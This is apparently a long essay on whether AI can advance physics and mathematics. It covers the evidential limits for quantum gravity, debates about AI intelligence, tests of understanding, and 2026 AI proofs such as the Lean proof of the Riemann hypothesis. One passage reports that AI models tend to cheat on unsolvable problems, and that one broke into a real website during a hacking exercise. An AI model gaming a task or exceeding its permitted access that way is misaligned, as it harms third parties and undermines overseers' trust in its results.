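P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

The last term represents how plausible the theories were before the data came in. The middle term compares how strongly each theory predicted the data. If both predicted the data equally well, that term is 1 and the odds don't change, whether a person or a machine does the reasoning.

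For theories that differ only at very high energies, the middle term is extremely close to 1. New physics at 10^16 GeV, for example, would have an effect of about one part in 10^24. Even an ideal reasoner with all the Large Hadron Collider's data could expect the odds to shift by less than one part in 10^30, and more intelligence would not change that figure.

Machines could still make better use of scarce data in at least three ways. They might show that one of the theories contradicts itself, which would settle the matter without an experiment. They might work out a consequence that no one had calculated and that existing instruments can measure. Or they might design a cheaper experiment. Each uses skills that AI has already shown in mathematics or calculation.

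The history of general relativity gives some reason for hope. In 1915 Einstein had little new data beyond a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but he also required his theory to agree with special relativity and to treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent. Very few simple theories met all of these conditions, so he didn't need much data to choose among them. String theory has far more candidates, since a common estimate is that its equations allow 10^500 or more versions of low-energy physics, and scarce data is not enough to choose among that many. How much a machine could do for quantum gravity therefore depends on whether the requirement of consistency leaves a few possible theories or an enormous number, which nobody yet knows.

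The lack of a test also makes it hard to trust an AI's claim of success. 4gravitons warns that an AI is more likely to cheat on a problem it can't solve, and mentions one that broke into a real website during an impossible hacking exercise. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean catches most such cheating, but a plausible but wrong theory of quantum gravity could survive for decades.

These difficulties affect some parts of physics more than others. Standards of evidence differ greatly across the field, and Smidt (2026) argues in *Physics Is Different* that machine learning is spreading unevenly as a result. A theory about a new material may be tested in a laboratory within weeks, while testing a theory about the Planck scale may require an instrument that nobody can build.

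### Schwartz against Ginsberg

At a meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2026, two physicists argued about where machine discovery is heading. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reports that one of them, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He measured their intelligence by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and said this was growing about tenfold a year. He added that people "are not growing much smarter" and suggested that a theory of everything may be beyond us, as chess is beyond a cat.

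Parameter counts don't support his argument. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. If that number had grown tenfold a year, a 2026 model would have 1.75 × 10^17. At two bytes per parameter, one copy would take up 350,000 terabytes and need about a million of the largest AI chips to hold it. No company could sell the answer to a physics problem for $2.30 using a model that large.

More parameters don't guarantee a more capable model either. Ansari and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as GPT-3. It scored 55 percent on the corrected CMT-Benchmark, a set of research-level problems far beyond anything GPT-3 could do. The quality and amount of training matter as well as size. The human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so if connections and parameters were comparable, Schwartz's measure would rate much smaller models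 as far less intelligent than people, even at calculations where they now match experts.

His conclusion holds without this measure. In early 2025, models failed most research-level problems in physics, and by October 2026 the best model could solve nearly all the problems in a new collection. Human ability did not change noticeably in those 20 months. But the evidence shows rapid improvement at answering definite questions, which is a narrower ability than the general intelligence he had in mind.

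Schwartz also claimed that physicists working with AI could produce "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one Einstein". He pictured talent as a bell curve that AI shifts upward, and the arithmetic is less outlandish than it sounds. If one person in 10 billion has Einstein's level of talent, the threshold is about 6.4 standard deviations above average. For 10,000 times as many people to cross it, the share must rise to one in a million, which would put the threshold 4.8 standard deviations above the new average. That requires a shift of 1.6 standard deviations, which is about the difference between an average person and someone at the 95th percentile.

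But 10,000 Einsteins would not make 10,000 times as many discoveries. They would share the same colliders and telescopes, and many would have the same idea at the same time. If Rescher's law holds, even 10,000 times the total effort would not double the number of first-rate results in the earlier example. Einstein himself benefited from working soon after experiments had exposed several faults in the old theories. Schwartz's forecast depends on a supply of accessible problems as well as talent.

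Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, argued that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that so far only humans do it. He also said that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while the best physicists give a different one.

The results in mathematics contradict his point about consensus. Many experts were sure that the exponent for multiplying tables was 2, but OpenAI's system proved that it was 9/4. The answer to Aaronson and Kuperberg's question and the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture also went against expert opinion. Other proofs, including that of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, confirmed what experts believed. Evidently a model that learned from human writing can depart from human opinion when it has a reliable way to check its answers. It is less clear whether a model can do so in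 a field without such checks.

Ginsberg's point about questions has held up better. Khot posed the Unique Games problem, Valiant posed the one about permanents, and mathematicians had been asking about smooth flows since before computers existed. A person chose each problem and stated it precisely. This fits Chandra and colleagues' impression that agents lack taste.

It is less obvious that a shortage of questions holds fundamental physics back, because physicists already know that they want to identify dark matter and explain the amount of dark energy. But they lack smaller questions that are definite enough to answer and likely to help answer the larger ones. As a teenager, Einstein wondered what he would see if he could catch up with a beam of light, and that question helped him more in developing relativity than a general wish to understand space and time would have. If machines can't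 find such questions, people will still have to, however quickly machines can answer them.

That division of labor may not last. Schwartz and Ginsberg each predicted that AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade. People may also get worse at asking them. New researchers used to learn the techniques of their field by solving problems like those in TheoPhysEval as first projects. Chandra and colleagues think it no longer makes sense to assign such a problem for the sake of the result. If physicists acquire their taste partly by doing long calculations, a generation that leaves the calculations to machines may have less of it.

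## Having a correct theory without understanding it

A machine might produce a correct theory of quantum gravity that no physicist understands. Physicists could still calculate with it and compare the results with experiments. Whether they would have reached a limit of human understanding depends on what it takes to understand a theory.

### Four tests of understanding

Tests of whether someone understands a theory might include predicting the results of experiments, deriving the theory's consequences from its principles, explaining it to other people, or knowing roughly what to expect before calculating. Quantum mechanics is a good case for comparing these tests, because physicists can make very accurate predictions with it but find it hard to picture.

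Accurate prediction alone seems too weak a test of understanding. Physicists pass it easily. Their calculated value for the strength of the electron's magnetism agrees with the measured value to about one part in a trillion. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment. It would transform science, but scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

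Being able to derive a result is also too weak a test of understanding. A student can derive the energy levels of hydrogen from Schrödinger's equation by following a textbook line by line, and a computer can do the same algebra.

Physicists teach quantum mechanics to thousands of undergraduates every year, and most of the students learn to use it, but their teachers disagree about what the theory describes. When *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 physicists in 2025, no interpretation had the support of much more than a third of them.

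The fourth test comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, and Krenn and colleagues adopt it. It has two parts:

- People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

Picturing a theory is only one way to meet this test. An electron trapped in a box of width *L* has a lowest energy of *h*²/8*mL*², where *h* is Planck's constant and *m* is the electron's mass, so halving the width quadruples the energy. A physicist can tell without the formula that squeezing an electron raises its energy. The same reasoning applies to quantum dots, crystals a few billionths of a meter across that glow when light hits them. Smaller dots confine their electrons more tightly, so they emit higher-energy light, which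 is bluer.

Feynman said in 1964 that nobody understands quantum mechanics. He was right if understanding means being able to picture what happens. By de Regt and Dieks's test, he understood it better than almost anyone, and the diagrams he invented help other physicists see which processes matter before calculating.

Much of the evidence that experts acquire such intuitions comes from the way they work, but some comes from brain scans. In 2021 Robert Mason, Reinhard Schumacher and Marcel Just scanned ten physics professors while they thought about concepts such as dark matter and fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons. Concepts from modern physics activated regions associated with reasoning about unobservable things and with checking ideas against firmer knowledge. Experts' brains therefore seem to represent these concepts in an organized way, though the scans did not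 test whether the professors could predict anything.

A physicist can pass de Regt and Dieks's test and still find quantum mechanics bizarre, but its strangeness has not stopped physicists from making discoveries. They would have a bigger problem if they had no idea what a theory implied until a machine calculated it.

### Whether machines can pass on what they know

Krenn and colleagues describe three ways in which a computer can contribute to understanding. It can be a microscope, simulating things that nobody can observe, such as the motion of a virus's proteins. It can be a source of inspiration, producing a surprising result that people then explain and generalize. Or it can be an agent that understands something itself, though in 2022 they had found no example of this.

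They also argued that a machine that understands something should be able to transfer that understanding to a person. This is a useful practical test because it doesn't require anyone to look inside the machine. But a failed lesson could mean either that the machine doesn't understand the subject or that the student can't learn it.

Matthew Schwartz, who later forecast that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years, took up the second possibility in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022). He compared Krenn's requirement to the saying, often attributed to Rutherford, that you don't understand a concept unless you can explain it to a child. He replied that a Nobel laureate and a child have the same kind of brain, so explaining something to a child is much easier than explaining it to a different kind of mind. He expected machines to use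 concepts that people may never understand, and compared teaching us those concepts to teaching calculus to a cat.

He is right that failing to teach someone does not prove that the teacher lacks understanding. But like the mysterians' examples from other animals, the comparison with a cat is weak because cats lack the language and mathematics that people and machines share.

### The top-quark classifier

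Schwartz's best evidence comes from his own field. A top quark decays almost at once into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W boson usually decays into two more quarks. If the top quark was moving fast, the particles from all three quarks merge into one narrow spray, called a jet. Lighter quarks and gluons produce far more jets, so experimenters need a way to pick out the ones from top quarks.

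The traditional method uses what physicists know about the decay. They look for three clumps of energy in the jet, two of which have a combined mass close to that of the W boson. Physicists can instead train a neural network on simulated jets of both kinds, without programming in anything about W bosons. According to Schwartz, the networks do significantly better.

Physicists have tried to find out why by examining a network's internal activity, fitting its output with formulas, or measuring how much each input contributes to the result. These methods recover some simple quantities that people understand, but Schwartz reports that the full network always does better than those quantities alone. He thinks this extra performance is the whole point of using the machine, and he expects the gap between what people can interpret and what the machine can do to keep growing.

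Later work is less discouraging. Within weeks of Schwartz's article, Ranit Das, Gregor Kasieczka and David Shih published a method for choosing the most informative quantities from a list of more than 7,000. Each is a definite formula built from the energies of the particles in a jet and the angles between them. With only ten of these quantities, a small network matched much deeper ones that had about a hundred times as many parameters. The best networks remained ahead, so Schwartz's "always" still held, but the unexplained part of their advantage had become quite small. To gain an intuition from the ten formulas, a physicist would still have to work out what each one responds to.

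Part of the remaining margin may come from flaws in the simulations used to train the networks, rather than from knowledge about top quarks. A network can exploit a detail that exists only in the simulation. In 2024 the ATLAS team compared several of these classifiers and found that the most accurate ones also had the largest uncertainties. A physicist who doesn't know what a classifier relies on can't easily tell how much of its advantage will carry over to real collisions.

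Schwartz also suggested that symmetries matter to physicists mainly because they make laws easier for us to grasp, and that they might matter less for machines. The top-quark problem gives some evidence against this. In 2022 Alexander Bogatskiy and colleagues built the symmetry of special relativity into a classifier, and it beat networks with many more parameters. Symmetry helps a machine too, because the machine doesn't have to learn the same fact separately for every direction and speed.

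### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a convenient place to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because computers have been far stronger than people for two decades. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that human players lacked. Their experiment, first published in 2023, had four steps:

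1. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plan it chose from plans it rejected. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They discarded candidates that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, and candidates that already appeared in the games of human masters.
3. They gave four top grandmasters puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, and then showed them what AlphaZero would have played.
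4. They tested the grandmasters on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four players solved more puzzles after the lesson than before it. Some of the plans broke the usual rules of thumb, for example by giving up a piece for an advantage that appears only many moves later. The players learned the concepts from examples, much as they had learned most of what they knew about chess, so nobody had to put the concepts into words.

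The experiment shows that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but not how much. Each player solved only a few dozen puzzles, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the type of position. A bigger limitation is that the second step removed concepts that were hard to teach even to another version of AlphaZero, so the players never faced the cases where Schwartz would expect them to fail.

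### Experiments that machines designed

Krenn and colleagues describe an example from physics in which a computer search for new quantum experiments found one with much more entanglement than expected. The physicists worked out why and discovered a new way to produce entanglement.

Two crystals are enough to explain the idea. Each occasionally turns a laser photon into a pair of photons. Every new pair starts with both photons in state 0, and a device after the first crystal changes both to state 1. The photons then pass through the second crystal along exactly the same paths as its own pairs. A pair that comes out is in state 1 if the first crystal made it and state 0 if the second did. If nothing reveals which crystal made the pair, quantum mechanics describes it as a combination of both possibilities, so the photons are entangled. A third crystal, with another device before it, adds a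 third possibility. Once physicists had seen this, they could predict what a longer row of crystals would do without running the search again, which is what de Regt and Dieks require.

A later search produced designs that have been harder to understand. In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 computer-generated designs for gravitational wave detectors, many of which should be more sensitive than the designs people have proposed. Adhikari has worked on LIGO for decades, but he found the early designs incomprehensible. They had no symmetry and looked like a tangle of lasers and mirrors. One of them sent light around an additional three-kilometer ring before it reached the detector. After months of work, the physicists realized that the ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari thought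 it could have made LIGO 10 to 15 percent more sensitive from the start.

Physicists have explained only some of the 50 designs. They can trust the unexplained ones to a fair extent, because the laws of optics are known and anyone can simulate the detector. But without knowing why a design works, they can't say which parts are essential or how to adapt the idea to another instrument.

### Two proofs from November 2026

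Mathematics now offers a sharper test, because two AI proofs from the same month led to very different results.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how many fewer queries a quantum computer needs than a classical one to answer questions about random data. Both have to read a long string of bits, but each quantum query can cover many positions at once. After *T* queries, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree *d* at most 2*T*. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has a substantial influence on such a polynomial, however many bits there are.

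PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a bit is the change in *f* when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, which is true for half of the inputs, so its influence is 0.02.

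If there is always an influential bit, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and so on until the rest hardly matter. The new proof shows that, when the polynomial's value varies by a fixed amount, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶. The ordinary computer therefore needs more looks than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

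Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, found the proof with an unreleased Anthropic model on the third day of a run. It announced the result on November 6. Two days later, Aaronson wrote that experts had gone through the proof and understood it, though he had not yet understood it himself. He linked to an exposition by Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan.

The four were unusually well prepared because they had proved a special case in August, in which the quantum computer reads its input in a fixed number of rounds. The AI proof also builds on published ideas, though they told PSI that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way".

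The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which is 1,000 when the limit is one million.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with no readable version. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had accepted the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been formally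 proved never to accept a false proof.

Mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how well people understood them. A proof about fluids without viscosity came first, because people could already read it. A Navier–Stokes proof with a clear strategy but a rough text came second, and the Riemann proof came last.

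### How far people understand the Riemann proof

Two weeks later, mathematicians knew the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the proof into 14 components and three main stages. Bernhard Riemann used the zeta function to study primes. Each of the function's relevant zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to *x*, and the wave's size grows as some power of *x*. The hypothesis is that this power is always one half.

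1. The proof first establishes a ceiling. Certain weighted counts of primes never exceed their expected values by much more than *x*^(1/2), throughout ranges that start as far out as one likes.
2. A zero with a larger power would eventually break through the ceiling. If the power were 0.6, the wave at *x* = 10^20 would be of order 10^12, while the ceiling would be nearer 10^10. So there are no such zeros.
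3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs. A zero with a power below one half would have a partner above it, which step 2 has ruled out.

Number theorists are comfortable with the last two steps. Almost all the difficulty is in establishing the ceiling, which relies on chains of theta lifts, operations that each convert one highly symmetric function into another. A chain has about √*x* links, so at *x* = 10^20 it would have about ten billion.

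The accounts people have written so far stop at this point. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the ceiling to 13 numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound underived. The Lean code contains the missing steps, so nobody doubts that they are correct.

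| | Aaronson–Ambainis | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 6 | November 20 |
| Form | Paper and Lean proof | Lean proof only |
| Human understanding by early December | Experts understand it and have written an exposition | Experts know the outline but cannot yet explain the central estimate |

Mathematicians want to close this gap. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, explain the proof. But in late November the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

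### Length, unfamiliarity and incomprehensibility

Readers can fail to understand a proof because it is too long, because its ideas are new or badly explained, or because no human mind could grasp it. Only the last would be a limit on human understanding.

Much of the Riemann proof's length was unnecessary. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000 pages, most of which he said were probably not needed. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000.

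At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, the original code would take about 16 years to read, and the compact version less than a month. One person could read the whole compact version, though reading every line wouldn't be enough to understand the proof.

Proofs often get shorter after people understand them better. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page proof that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages.

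Some proofs are hard to shorten. The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions have different colors. The original proof, from 1976, used a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. Twenty years later mathematicians had reduced the number to 633, but they still have no proof that a person could check by hand. They understand the strategy and why each case matters, but they have not found a reason that would make the checking unnecessary, and there may not be one.

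Unfamiliarity is a different problem, and poor writing makes it worse. When Dana Moshkovitz first read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, she told Aaronson that it felt like the work of someone on psychedelics. She complained that much of it was unclear and that it mentioned earlier results without explaining their relevance, both of which a better author could fix.

To show that a proof is incomprehensible, one would need to rule out these other explanations. Experts would have to fail to understand it for many years, even with good expositions and the shortest version available. No AI result is close to meeting that standard yet. Mathematicians took about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and they have had the Riemann proof for only two weeks.

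The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced more exact terms for such cases. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every part of it that is relevant to justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know all those parts. The first kind of opacity can lessen over time. The Riemann proof was opaque to everyone on November 20 and is somewhat less so now.

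Essential opacity is much more common and less serious than cognitive closure, though the two sound similar. Any long supercomputer calculation is essentially opaque to everybody, but climate scientists can still understand why a simulated atmosphere warms. People can therefore understand a result even when no person could follow the process that produced it, as with the short axiom for logic that Wolfram's search found.

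### Whether people need to understand

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has been developing in the opposite order from physics. People first predicted patterns, as Mayan astronomers did with eclipses, then found formulas that fit the data, such as Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and then found principles from which the formulas follow. Early AI systems looked for explicit formulas, but many of the best-known recent ones predict well without providing any. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, forecasts the weather without using the equations of fluid flow.

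As a caveat, Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems might develop a kind of mathematics that they can share with one another but cannot explain to people. Insisting on human explanations would then only slow the systems down. Shalyt and colleagues do not adopt this view, because they think physics would still need explicit theories that experiments can refute.

Their argument is encouraging for fundamental physics. A system like GraphCast works because it can learn from decades of weather data. There are no comparable data about quantum gravity, so a machine could not discover the theory by fitting patterns. It would probably have to start from principles, as Einstein did. People have a much better chance of understanding a theory that follows from a few stated principles than one spread over billions of parameters.

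De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take a stricter view of mathematics. They hold that people should be able to grasp and share a proof, and that proofs are special because a reader can check them without trusting anybody. Accepting the Riemann proof today does require trusting software, but anyone can run the checkers, which several teams wrote independently. Most mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long, without having read it. The Riemann proof also became more than 200 times shorter in five days, so it seems premature to call it "empty".

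### What is lost without understanding

People who don't understand a theory might lose the ability to find errors in it. In mathematics, finding errors now depends less on human understanding than it used to. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that people using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours.

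A computer check of one version of an argument can still give false confidence in another version. Torres describes work by Alexander Bastounis and two co-authors showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof that accompanied it. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who studied the written proof to understand it might be studying an argument that no computer had checked.

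In physics, the greater danger is not knowing where a theory stops working. Suppose a program learns to predict a pendulum's period from thousands of swings of up to 10 degrees. For a given length, the period varies by only about 0.2 percent over that range, so the program's predictions may ignore the size of the swing. But at 90 degrees the period is 18 percent longer than for small swings. Someone who has derived the usual formula knows that it assumes small angles, and can say in advance where it will fail. With only the program, they would have to find out by experiment, which no one could do at the Planck scale.

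Understanding also helps people choose what to ask next. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following its predicted path. Because they had a theory of why planets move, they could ask what might be pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier's calculations led observers to Neptune. Retraining a program that only predicted positions could have improved its forecasts for Uranus without giving anyone a reason to look for another planet. Shalyt and colleagues argue more generally that a predictor with no explicit structure cannot run into a crisis, because its owners can always adjust it to fit the data.

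An answer can even make a good problem less likely to lead to new ideas. A few days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters had little use for the answer, and much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it.

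If machines supply the proofs, somebody still has to explain them, and mathematicians have traditionally received much less credit for explaining than for proving. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities reward "motivated explanations" of known results as they have rewarded new proofs. Machines may do some of the explaining too. AI found a Riemann proof that people could not follow, and soon afterward it helped make that proof somewhat easier to follow. AI helped write Rubinstein's guide to the proof, and Claude helped cut the code from 17 million lines to 76,000.
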